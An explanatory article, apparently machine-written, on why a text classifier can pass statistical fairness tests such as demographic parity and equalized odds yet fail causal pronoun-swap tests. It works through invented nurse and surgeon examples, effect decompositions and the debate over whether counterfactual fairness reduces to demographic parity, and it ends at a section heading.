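# Why a text classifier can pass a statistical fairness test and still fail a causal one

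## What do the statistical test and the causal test each measure?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, online forums use them to flag abusive comments, and recruiters can use them to sort people's profiles by occupation. Developers usually train a classifier on many correctly labeled texts, and it learns to rely on whatever words predict the labels. Some of these words reveal a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race on which predictions should not unfairly depend.

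Developers commonly use one of two tests to check whether a classifier's results depend on a person's group. A statistical test compares the classifier's average results across groups, using texts as people wrote them. A causal test changes only the words that mark a person's group, such as "she" or "Mr", and measures how much the results change.

A classifier that predicts a person's occupation from their biography can illustrate both tests. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained several such classifiers on biographies collected from the web. Recruiters often have to work out a candidate's occupation from a website, and a program that does this for them can affect who appears in a search. The researchers removed the opening sentence of each biography, which states the occupation, and had the classifier predict the occupation from the rest. They give the example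 of a fictional nurse, Nancy Lee, whose remaining biography mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of work in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. It also contains the words "She" and "Nancy". A human reader could guess her occupation without those two words, but a trained classifier may use them anyway if most of the nurses in its training data were women.

### Three rates and the statistical gap

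Suppose the label is "nurse". The positive prediction rate is the share of a group's texts that receive this label, rightly or wrongly. The true positive rate is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels "nurse". The false positive rate is the share of people in other occupations whom the classifier labels "nurse". The table gives invented counts for a test set of 100 women and 100 men.

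| | Biographies of women | Biographies of men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 50 | 20 |
| Nurses labelled "nurse" | 45 | 16 |
| People in other occupations | 50 | 80 |
| People in other occupations labelled "nurse" | 5 | 4 |

The classifier labels 45 + 5 = 50 of the 100 women as nurses, and 16 + 4 = 20 of the 100 men, so the positive prediction rates are 50% and 20%. The true positive rates are 45/50 = 90% for women and 16/20 = 80% for men. The false positive rates are 5/50 = 10% and 4/80 = 5%. The statistical gap is the women's rate minus the men's, so a positive gap means that the classifier gives the label more often to women. The gap is 30 percentage points for positive predictions, 10 for true positives and 5 for false positives.

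Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, write these gaps as formulas. G is the gender of the person described, Y is the true occupation and Ŷ is the classifier's answer. E stands for an average, which for a yes-or-no event is just the share of cases in which it happens, and the vertical bar means "among cases where". For an occupation y, the statistical gaps are:

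Positive prediction rate: E[Ŷ=y | G=female] − E[Ŷ=y | G=male]

True positive rate: E[Ŷ=y | G=female, Y=y] − E[Ŷ=y | G=male, Y=y]

False positive rate: E[Ŷ=y | G=female, Y≠y] − E[Ŷ=y | G=male, Y≠y]

Two well-known standards of fairness require some of these gaps to be zero. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*), requires equal positive prediction rates across groups. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity, in which they saw two faults. An organisation can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic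 parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. In the table, half of the women but only a fifth of the men are nurses, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have a positive prediction gap of 30 points, even though its true positive and false positive gaps would both be zero.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the true positive gap because it shows whether a classifier makes an existing imbalance worse. Men are 20 of the 70 nurses in the table (28.6%), but only 16 of the 61 nurses the classifier labels correctly (26.2%). De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the minority gender's share of an occupation shrinks in this way whenever that gender has the lower true positive rate. An employer who searched with such a classifier would see a larger gender imbalance than the occupation really has.

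A classifier with 28 occupations has 28 true positive gaps, some positive and some negative, and a plain average would let them cancel. Chen and colleagues instead combine the gaps into one figure using the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap.

### Setting gender instead of observing it

In the formulas above, "G=female" selects the biographies that are about women. The causal gap replaces this with do(G=female). The do-operator, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) describes it as a minimally invasive change that sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves all other relationships as they were. For example, rain is frequent on days when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make rain more likely.

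For the occupation classifier, do(G=female) means taking every nurse's biography, the men's included, and putting it into female wording. do(G=male) means putting the same biographies into male wording. The causal gap in the true positive rate is then:

E[Ŷ=y | do(G=female), Y=y] − E[Ŷ=y | do(G=male), Y=y]

Leaving out the condition Y=y gives the causal gap in the positive prediction rate over all biographies. Replacing it with Y≠y gives the causal gap in the false positive rate.

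Some critics object to writing do() around a variable such as gender or race, because no experimenter can set it. Pearl answers that the expression describes an ideal intervention and still carries information about things people can do. For example, if smoking had no effect on cancer, raising cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer either, and we could know this without forcing anyone to smoke. The difficulty is smaller with text. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) point out that they edit words and not people's identities, so the intervention is well defined, and anyone with a text editor can carry it out.

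### Swapping the pronouns in one sentence

The editing starts from a list of identity words to swap. Chen and colleagues' list pairs "he" with "she", "himself" with "herself" and "Mr" with "Ms", and adds one-way rules for words such as "Mrs", "hers" and "him". An invented sentence from a nurse's biography serves as an example: "She runs a surgical ward, and her colleagues often ask her for advice."

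1. The identity words in it are "She", "her" and "her".
2. "She" becomes "He".
3. The "her" in front of "colleagues" shows possession, so it becomes "his".
4. The "her" after "ask" is the object of the verb, so it becomes "him".
5. Every other word stays: "He runs a surgical ward, and his colleagues often ask him for advice."

This edited copy is a counterfactual text. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", so the software has to work out which one applies. Chen and colleagues use a program that tags each word with its part of speech. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fixed rules about the neighbouring words, designed so that swapping a text twice restores the original.

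The classifier then processes both versions. Suppose it gives "nurse" a probability of 0.81 for the female wording and 0.74 for the male, a difference of +0.07. If both probabilities are high enough to produce the label "nurse", the text adds nothing to a gap in true positive rates, which is calculated from labels. Garg and colleagues use the scores and average the absolute differences. If the difference is +0.07 for half the texts and -0.07 for the other half, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.07. Chen and colleagues keep the sign because only a signed gap shows which gender the classifier favours and can be compared with a statistical gap.

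Researchers also disagree on which words belong on the list. Chen and colleagues' pairs contain no first names, so a male version of Nancy Lee's biography would still use the name Nancy. Demir and colleagues swap pronouns, titles and gendered nouns such as "mother", but not names. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, had a language model, Claude Opus, rewrite biographies of attorneys and paralegals. It changed pronouns, titles, gendered nouns and first names, including names in email addresses, and a second model checked each rewrite. The causal gap therefore depends on which identity words are swapped, and a clumsy swap can distort it.

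### Other people's texts, or the same text twice

The 70 nurses from the count table illustrate how the two tests use data. Each biography now has two versions, the original and the edited copy. Each entry is the number of biographies that the classifier labels "nurse", and the numbers are again invented.

| | Female wording | Male wording |
|---|---|---|
| 50 biographies of women | 45 (as written) | 42 (edited) |
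| 20 biographies of men | 17 (edited) | 16 (as written) |
| All 70 | 62 | 58 |

The statistical gap uses only the texts as written. It compares 45 out of 50 with 16 out of 20, which gives the 10 points found earlier. The causal gap compares the two columns. The classifier recognises 62 of the 70 nurses in female wording and 58 of the same 70 in male wording, a difference of 4 in 70, or 5.7 points. Both figures are correct and come from the same classifier and the same 70 people.

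The two tests measure different things because the statistical test compares biographies of different people, which differ in more than their pronouns. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) counted the verbs, adjectives and adverbs that occurred more than 500 times in a large set of Wikipedia biographies. "Presiding" and "oversee" were among the verbs most over-represented in biographies of men, and "cooking" and "danced" were among those most over-represented in biographies of women. A classifier can respond to such words whether or not it responds to "she", and the statistical gap includes both effects. The causal test compares each biography with an edited copy of itself, so words like "cooking" and "presiding" are the same in both versions and cancel out in the subtraction.

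Bertrand and Mullainathan, whom De-Arteaga and colleagues cite as a forerunner, ran an earlier experiment of the same kind on people instead of a classifier. They answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, changing only the names to signal gender and race, and counted the invitations to interview.

The two tests also require different data and access. To measure a statistical gap in true positive rates, an auditor needs three facts about each biography: the person's gender, the true occupation and the classifier's prediction. Hardt and colleagues call this sort of criterion "oblivious" because it does not depend on the text itself or on how the classifier works. An outside auditor could compute the gap from a log of past decisions. To measure the causal gap, the auditor must be able to run the classifier on new texts, since nobody has ever submitted the edited copies. But the auditor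 does not need to know the true occupations to measure the causal gap in positive predictions.

### Whose gender

In all of these formulas, G is the gender of the person the biography describes, who may not be its author. De-Arteaga and colleagues took each person's gender from the pronouns in the text, and note that they could not be sure who had written it. People often write their own biographies in the third person, but a colleague or employer may also write them.

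Dinan and colleagues separate three roles in which gender can affect a text: the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. Swapping "she" for "he" changes the gender of the person spoken about but not the author's style. That can matter for biographies, because De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on LinkedIn that found women more modest than men about their accomplishments. If a nurse plays down her record in her own biography, the modest wording remains after the pronouns are swapped.

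*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes fairness towards the user who writes to a system from fairness towards a third person, such as a job candidate whom the system evaluates. Occupation classification involves the second kind, so the test is meant to protect the people described in the biographies. Swapping the pronouns in those biographies would not detect a first-person problem, such as a chatbot giving worse advice to users with women's names.

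### Counterfactual fairness for people and for words

The causal test descends from a definition that had nothing to do with text. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if its prediction for an individual would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, for a person with protected attribute A=a and other observed characteristics X=x, the definition requires

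P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U)=y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U)=y | X=x, A=a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. U stands for background factors that nobody observes, and the arrow means that an intervention sets A to the value shown. To work out the right-hand side, one first infers what the person's background factors probably were, given everything known about the person. One then sets the attribute to its other value, and recalculates everything that the attribute influences, ending with the prediction.

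In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also drive red cars more often, though they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If one of these drivers had been of another race, the car might well have been another colour and the premium lower, so pricing by colour fails the definition even though race is not an input. In a linear version of the example, a model that uses both race and colour passes, because including race lets the model correct for the part of the colour preference unrelated to aggression.

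For Nancy Lee, the definition covers far more than pronouns. Had she been a man, she might have studied something else, worked on a different ward, or described the same job in other terms, and the counterfactual biography would have to include all of that. Nobody knows how to write such a biography, so Garg and colleagues defined a narrower requirement for text, called counterfactual token fairness (a token is roughly a word). A classifier meets it if swapping one identity word for another never changes the score by more than a set margin. The baseline model in their study exceeded any reasonable margin, giving "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

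Garg and colleagues say their version of counterfactual fairness is more limited than the general one. An occupation classifier that ignored every pronoun and title but gave lower scores to anyone who had attended a women's college would have a causal gap of zero on Chen and colleagues' list. It would still fail Kusner and colleagues' definition, because a male applicant with the same background would have attended a different college.

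## How can the statistical gap be zero while the causal gap is not?

The statistical gap combines a classifier's response to identity words with its response to every other difference between women's and men's texts, and the two can cancel out. For example, female pronouns may lower the chance of a label while women's biographies contain more of the other words that raise it.

### Surgeons with equal true positive rates

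All the figures in this example are invented. A test set holds the biographies of 1,000 female surgeons and 1,000 male surgeons. Of the women's biographies, 80% mention a fellowship, a period of specialised training that many surgeons take after their general training. Of the men's, 60% do. The table gives the share of each kind of biography that the classifier labels "surgeon".

| | With "he" | With "she" |
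|---|---|---|
| Mentions a fellowship | 90% | 82% |
| Does not mention one | 50% | 42% |

Among the 1,000 women, 800 mention a fellowship. The classifier recognises 82% of them (656) and 42% of the other 200 (84), for a total of 740 and a true positive rate of 74%. Among the 1,000 men, 600 mention a fellowship. The classifier recognises 90% of them (540) and 50% of the other 400 (200), which is also 740, so the statistical gap in true positive rates is zero.

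Now suppose an auditor swaps the pronouns. With "he" in place of "she", the classifier recognises 720 + 100 = 820 of the 1,000 women. With "she" in place of "he", it recognises 492 + 168 = 660 of the 1,000 men. In both groups, female wording lowers the number of surgeons recognised by 80 per thousand, so the causal gap is −8 points. The drop is the same for biographies with and without a fellowship, so it does not come from one unusual kind of biography.

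The women reach 74% only because more of them mention a fellowship. Among people who mention one, women have an 82% chance of recognition and men have a 90% chance.

### Adding and subtracting one term

The auditor's swap has produced a set of texts that nobody wrote, the women's biographies with male words. Subtracting the true positive rate on these texts and adding it back leaves the statistical gap unchanged:

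Statistical gap = (women's texts as written − the same texts with male words) + (women's texts with male words − men's texts as written)

0 = (74 − 82) + (82 − 74) = −8 + 8

"74 − 82" is the causal gap, measured on the women's texts, because only the identity words change. "82 − 74" is the composition difference, because both sets of texts have male wording and only the rest of the content differs. The table shows that mentions of a fellowship are 20 points more common in women's biographies and raise the recognition rate by 40 points, so the composition difference is 20% of 40 points, or 8 points.

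The identity holds for any classifier because the middle term cancels whatever its value. The two gaps are therefore equal only if the composition difference is zero. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) proves a general form of the same step. Any comparison of two groups under two conditions equals a change of condition within one group plus a comparison of the two groups under a single condition.

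An auditor could equally start from the men's biographies with female words. For the surgeons this gives −8 and +8 again, because "she" costs the same on every kind of text. For the 70 nurses in the earlier count table, the answer depends a little on whose texts the auditor edits:

| Nurses' texts used for the swap | Causal gap | Composition difference | Statistical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 women's | 90 − 84 = 6 | 84 − 80 = 4 | 10 |
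| The 20 men's | 85 − 80 = 5 | 90 − 85 = 5 | 10 |
| All 70 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 10 |

The bottom row is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of biographies. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) give the formula for this version in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*. For each group, they take the observed rate and subtract the rate after an intervention that puts everyone in that group. For the nurses, the observed rate for women is 90%, and the rate with all 70 biographies in female wording is 88.6%, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. For men, the rates are 80% and 82.9%, a difference of −2.9. The statistical gap equals the causal gap plus the first difference minus the second: 5.7 + 1.4 + 2.9 = 10.

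### A classifier that ignores pronouns

One change to the surgeon example gives the reverse case, in which the classifier passes the causal test but fails the statistical one. Suppose that the classifier does not use pronouns and recognises 90% of surgeons who mention a fellowship and 50% of those who do not, whatever their gender. Swapping the pronouns then changes nothing, so the causal gap is zero. But the classifier recognises 82% of the women (720 + 100 out of 1,000) and 74% of the men, so the statistical gap is +8 points.

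The University of California, Berkeley, admissions figures that Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975 had a similar pattern. Men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to gain admission. Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce this gap with a simple model in which the university ignores gender. In the model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, and the rest apply to arts and humanities departments, which admit 10%. Multiplying the 20-point difference in applications by the 70-point difference in admission rates gives the 14-point gap. Plečko and Bareinboim write the gap in such models as α + λβ, where α is what gender itself adds to the chance of admission, λ is the difference in how often the two groups choose science, and β is what choosing science adds. The surgeon classifier has the same form, with α = −0.08, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.4,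 so its gap is −0.08 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.

Suppose a developer has the classifier that ignores pronouns and must close its 8-point statistical gap. The developer could lower the score of any text that contains "she" until recognition falls by 8 points on both kinds of biography. The rates for "she" would then go from 90% and 50% to 82% and 42%, the same as in the original surgeon classifier. This removes the statistical gap of +8 points but creates a causal gap of −8 points. The table shows the results for penalties of different sizes.

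| Points lost for "she" | Causal gap | Statistical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +8 |
| 3 | −3 | +5 |
| 8 | −8 | 0 |
| 12 | −12 | −4 |

With a penalty of 3 points, the statistical gap favours women while the causal gap favours men. Researchers have also measured gaps with opposite signs in trained occupation classifiers. No penalty brings both gaps to zero, because they always differ by the 8-point composition difference. The developer could instead reduce that difference by making the classifier rely less on the fellowship. If mentioning the fellowship raised recognition by 20 points instead of 40, the composition difference would fall to 4 points. But the fellowship is useful evidence that someone is a surgeon, so relying less on it may lead to more mistakes.

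Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, treat this kind of adjustment as a form of affirmative action. They hold every other source of a disparity fixed and let a decision-maker change only how the protected attribute counts. As the adjustment grows, the disparity shrinks, reaches zero when the adjustment equals the disparity from the other sources, and then grows in the other direction. They call a policy "narrowly tailored", a term from American case law on affirmative action, if its adjustment is between zero and the amount that eliminates the disparity. For the surgeons, that range is a penalty of 0 to 8 points. They describe the choice as a trade-off between equal treatment and equal outcomes. The arithmetic of the penalty is the same whether one calls it compensation for men or discrimination against women.

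Nobody has to intend the penalty. A developer can instruct the training software to keep the statistical gap small, and the software may do this by changing how much weight the classifier gives the protected attribute. In a companion paper, *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim tested this on synthetic data modelled on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained three classifiers and measured the gap in false positive rates between two racial groups, along with the direct effect, the part of the gap due to the classifier's own use of race.

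| Classifier | Gap in false positive rates | Direct effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.476 | +0.381 | 90.4% |
| Gap held to half | −0.238 | +0.620 | 90.4% |
| Direct and other effects each held to half | −0.238 | +0.191 | 90.1% |

In the unconstrained classifier, the direct effect already offset part of the overall gap. When the researchers required the gap to be halved, training increased this offset by making the direct effect more than 60% larger. Two of the classifiers have the same statistical gap, but one has a direct effect about three times as large as the other. The one with the smaller direct effect was slightly less accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the statistical gap would have had no reason to choose it. Rebalancing a text classifier's training data can also enlarge its causal gap.

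In theory, such results should be expected. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that requiring a zero gap in positive predictions during training is almost never enough to control the underlying causal effects.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The composition difference of 8 points can have more than one source. Being a woman may lead a surgeon to take a fellowship or to mention it, for example because hiring committees expect more of female candidates. The difference may also come from age. If surgery admitted few women until recently, female surgeons will be younger on average than male ones, and younger surgeons may be more likely to have taken a fellowship.

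Zhang and Bareinboim separate these sources by dividing an observed disparity into three effects:

- The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the decision-maker sees a different value of the protected attribute and everything else stays as it was.
- The indirect effect is the change that passes through a mediator, meaning something that the attribute influences and that in turn influences the outcome. The fellowship is a mediator if being a woman makes a surgeon more likely to take one.
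- The spurious effect comes from a confounder, such as age, which the attribute does not influence but which is associated with the attribute and also affects the outcome.

An example of the spurious effect is a company that hires on education alone, in a society where more educated people are less religious. The company never considers religion, but it hires every non-believer and no believers, a gap of 100 percentage points. In a simulation of this example, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, and the spurious effect accounts for the whole gap.

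To split the surgeons' composition difference, one needs to know what the same women would have written had they been men of the same age and background. Suppose that 70% of them would have mentioned a fellowship. With male wording, the classifier would recognise 70% × 90% + 30% × 50% = 78% of them. The three effects are then the steps between four sets of biographies:

| Biographies | Mention a fellowship | Labelled "surgeon" |
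|---|---|---|
| Women's, as written | 80% | 74% |
| The same texts with male words | 80% | 82% |
| What these women would have written as men | 70% | 78% |
| Men's, as written | 60% | 74% |

In symbols, let x₁ stand for women, x₀ for men and y for the label "surgeon". A subscript on y shows what gender the person is supposed to have had, and W stands for the mediators. So P(y_{x₀, W_{x₁}} | x₁) is the chance of the label for a woman if the classifier saw male wording but the fellowship and other mediators stayed as they are for her as a woman. Zhang and Bareinboim's definitions then give:

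Direct: DE = P(y_{x₀, W_{x₁}} | x₁) − P(y | x₁) = 82 − 74 = 8

Indirect: IE = P(y_{x₀, W_{x₁}} | x₁) − P(y_{x₀} | x₁) = 82 − 78 = 4

Spurious: SE = P(y_{x₀} | x₁) − P(y | x₀) = 78 − 74 = 4

Their causal explanation formula combines them:

P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀) = SE + IE − DE = 4 + 4 − 8 = 0

The direct effect has a minus sign because it measures what women would gain from male wording, whereas the causal gap measures what they lose from female wording. IE + SE is the composition difference. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the formula holds for decision rules of any mathematical form.

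The surgeon example compares true positive rates, so it includes only biographies of actual surgeons. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* extends the formula to comparisons within one true class. Restricting a comparison to one class can itself create associations. For example, female surgeons may be younger than male surgeons even though women in general are not younger than men, and any such age difference becomes part of the spurious effect.

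The word-substitution test measures only the direct effect. It returns −8 for the surgeons whether the other 8 points are indirect, spurious or a mixture, and an auditor needs no theory about fellowships to run it. Splitting the composition difference into indirect and spurious parts does require such a theory, because nobody can observe what the women would have written as men. The split also depends on what counts as the attribute. If the attribute is only the wording, as in the do(G=female) of the causal gap, nothing else in the text depends on it, so the whole composition difference is spurious. If the attribute is the person's gender, some of the difference may be indirect.

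In Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, the attribute is the person's gender, so the direct and indirect effects are both included. For the surgeons, these add up to an average of −8 + 4 = −4 points. If the whole composition difference were an indirect effect of gender, the average would be −8 + 8 = 0, and even a test of gender's total effect would show no average disadvantage to women. Zhang and Bareinboim produced such a cancellation in a simulation with 5,000 samples. The observed gap was only 0.009 and the total effect only −0.006, although the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8 in size, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

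Indirect and spurious effects can cancel too. In an invented example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company hires accountants based only on a test score. Women do better on the test than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. The indirect and spurious effects are each 14 points in opposite directions, so women and men have the same chance of a job. The direct effect is also zero, so an auditor would find no gap with either fairness test. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that whether this is fair depends on why the women leave. If they move willingly to other careers, the cancellation may be acceptable, but if adverse conditions drive them out, one could reasonably call the result unfair.

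### Identity words that never share a context

In the surgeon example, some women's and some men's biographies mention a fellowship, so the two groups overlap. Garg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two identity words never occur in the same context. A classifier can then be right on every text in the data, which satisfies equalized odds perfectly, and still be wrong on every counterfactual text, because swapping the identity words creates combinations of word and context that the data doesn't contain.

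For an invented version, suppose that all the female surgeons in the data are paediatric surgeons and all the male ones are orthopaedic surgeons. The classifier labels these shares of the biographies "surgeon":

| | With "she" | With "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric surgeons | 100% | 0% (never occurs) |
| Orthopaedic surgeons | 0% (never occurs) | 100% |

Both groups have a true positive rate of 100%. On the women's texts, the two-part identity gives (100 − 0) + (0 − 100) = 0, so the statistical gap is zero even though the causal gap is +100 points. Training does not penalise this behaviour, because no training text pairs "he" with paediatric surgery. A test set from the same source has no such text either, so the classifier's accuracy on it is perfect.

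The signed causal gap can also miss the problem here. Changing "he" to "she" in the men's biographies lowers recognition from 100% to 0%, a causal gap of −100 points. With equal numbers of women and men, the signed average over all the biographies is zero, while Garg and colleagues' absolute average would be 100 points.

Plečko and Bareinboim give a milder example, in which a company's treatment of gender depends on the applicant's age. Among younger applicants, women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to get the job, and among older applicants, men are 20 points less likely than women. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. The women in this example are more often young, so the average over women alone is a disadvantage of 3.6 points. Among younger applicants alone, it is the full 20 points.

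Garg and colleagues also describe the converse of their extreme case, in which a classifier gives every text and its counterfactual copy the same answer but is right only in contexts where one of the two identity words occurs. In the invented data, such a classifier might recognise every paediatric surgeon and no orthopaedic surgeon, whatever the pronouns. Its causal gap would be zero for every biography, but its statistical gap would be 100 points.

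## Can a test on observed data alone ever reveal the causal gap?

An auditor who has only the statistical gap cannot tell how much of it comes from identity words and how much from the composition difference. If the auditor has only records of outcomes, no further comparison of groups is enough to separate the two, whether it is made within each true class, at each score, or by some other rate.

### Two scenarios with identical records

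Hardt and colleagues call a fairness test oblivious if it depends only on how often each combination of true label, protected attribute and classifier's answer or score occurs. Demographic parity and equalized odds are both oblivious. To examine the limits of such tests, Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios that seem to differ greatly in fairness.

In the first, a feature X₁, such as the language someone speaks at home, reveals a person's group but gives no other information about the outcome. A second feature X₂, such as a driving record, is related to the group only through the outcome. The two groups have different outcome rates, so the most accurate score uses both features and in effect profiles people by group. A score that used only X₂ would seem fairer.

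In the second scenario, a feature X₃, such as wealth, differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of the outcome, such as repaying a loan. The most accurate score is X₃ itself, which does not use the group.

The two scenarios can nevertheless produce the same records. Let the group A and the outcome Y each be either 1 or −1, and let half the people belong to each group. In the first scenario, Y is 1 for 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1. X₁ equals A, and X₂ is Y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score is R* = X₁ + X₂. In group 1, the score centres on 1 + 1 = 2 if Y is 1 and on 1 − 1 = 0 if Y is −1. In group −1, it centres on 0 if Y is 1 and on −2 if Y is −1.

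Hardt and colleagues give wealth exactly this distribution in the second scenario. In group 1, it centres on 2 for 88% of people and on 0 for the other 12%, and in group −1, it centres on −2 for 88% and on 0 for 12%. The outcome depends on wealth alone, and the chance that Y is 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃)). Bayes' rule gives the same formula for the first scenario, with R* in place of X₃. For example, a score of 0.5 means a 73% chance that Y is 1 in both scenarios and in both groups.

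R* does not satisfy equalized odds. Subtracting A from it produces a score that does, and the records of this second score also match across the scenarios. The formulas show what would happen if someone changed only the stated group from −1 to 1 and left X₂ or X₃ alone:

| Score | Satisfies equalized odds | Change in score, first scenario | Change in score, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | No | +2 | 0 |
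| R* − A | Yes | 0 | −2 |

In the first scenario, subtracting A removes the profiling and leaves the driving record. In the second, it adds a penalty for belonging to group 1, which Hardt and colleagues call a form of "corrective discrimination". An auditor with only the observed data would have to give both scenarios the same verdict.

Another oblivious test would not help. R* passes a test of whether people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in both groups, and R* − A fails it, but this is true in both scenarios. Data on all three features would not be enough either, because X₃ = X₁ + X₂ fits either causal story, so the auditor has to know what the features mean. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) starts from this result and proposes causal criteria to get around it.

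Hardt and colleagues note that oblivious analysis is often the only option, since companies tend to keep their formulas and training data private. But anyone who can submit new texts to a classifier can swap the identity words and see whether the score changes. A score like the one in the first scenario will change, while one like the wealth score will not. The limit therefore applies to auditors who have only a log of past decisions, such as a regulator or journalist who was given a company's records but no access to its classifier.

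### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness, which concerns the person and not just the wording, is harder to test. Some researchers have argued that it reduces to a simple statistical test, and Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) proved two theorems to support this claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*.

The first theorem is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. In the law school example, a counterfactually fair predictor relies on a student's knowledge, a hidden attribute that race and gender do not influence in the assumed causal model. If knowledge has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions.

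The second theorem works in the opposite direction, starting from any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter treat this predictor's output, u, as the person's hidden attribute and define a new predictor that returns u. Changing the person's group leaves u unchanged, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair by construction. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they chose the causal model themselves, and they cite earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that a predictor with demographic parity can fail counterfactual fairness when someone else has already specified the causal model.

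Ricardo Silva, who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, rejected the second theorem in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He argues that the proof confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. Calling a number "knowledge" does not ensure that it would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group.

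Silva's counterexample uses one feature X, which could be a test score. Each person has two potential scores: X₀, the score they would get as a member of group 0, and X₁, the score they would get as a member of group 1. We only ever see one of them. Across the population the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. The predictor is

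Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

Standardising by group expresses each person's score as a number of standard deviations above or below their group's average. The standardised scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. One of Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark algorithms standardises predictions in the same way.

Suppose a person in group 0 has a prediction of 1, which is one standard deviation above the group's average. Had this person been in group 1, the prediction would have come from a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The table gives three cases.

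| Correlation ρ | Average prediction in the other group | Chance of a below-average prediction there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, and no data can establish this because nobody has both scores. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would reveal the means and standard deviations but not the correlation. Plečko and Bareinboim prove more generally that an auditor without the full equations cannot determine from observational data whether a predictor is counterfactually fair, even if the auditor knows which variables affect which and there are no hidden common causes.

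In Silva's example, the average prediction would be the same if everyone belonged to group 0 as if everyone belonged to group 1, whatever the value of ρ. When ρ is below 1, some people would gain from a change of group and others would lose the same total amount. Kusner and colleagues considered basing their definition on such averages, which would require weaker assumptions. They rejected this because the averages can be equal even when individuals are affected in opposite ways. Assuming that there are no such opposite effects is "a counterfactual claim in disguise".

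Silva agrees that demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong assumptions. Suppose X = A + ε, where ε is a personal factor that would stay the same if the person belonged to a different group. If the predictor is a linear function of A and X, it can satisfy demographic parity only by depending on X − A alone. This difference is ε, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But the true equation might instead be X = A + ε_A, where a person's ε depends on the group. The same predictor is then not counterfactually fair, and no experiment can distinguish the two equations.

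A different definition of the counterfactual removes the problem of the unknown correlation. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) treats some influences as noise, such as a neighbour who distracts a student from homework, and redraws that noise for the counterfactual, so only the distribution of predictions matters. Under the paper's causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of a latent variable V. An auditor still needs the causal model to work out V, so the test uses more than the raw records.

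The first theorem holds in a restricted form. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the fairness definition covers the attribute's total effect and the predictor uses only background factors that are independent of the attribute. The implication can fail if the predictor also uses something fixed before the attribute. For example, a classifier that judged surgeons only by age would be counterfactually fair but would still have a statistical gap if female surgeons were younger on average.

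Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem is correct about the causal model they build around the predictor. But Silva's objection is decisive for an auditor, who wants to know about the people the predictor will judge. Failing demographic parity can show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair, provided the assumptions of the first theorem hold, but passing does not show that it is counterfactually fair.

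Word substitution avoids the unknown ρ because the auditor has both versions of each text, though only for a change of wording.

### Three ways that data can become biased

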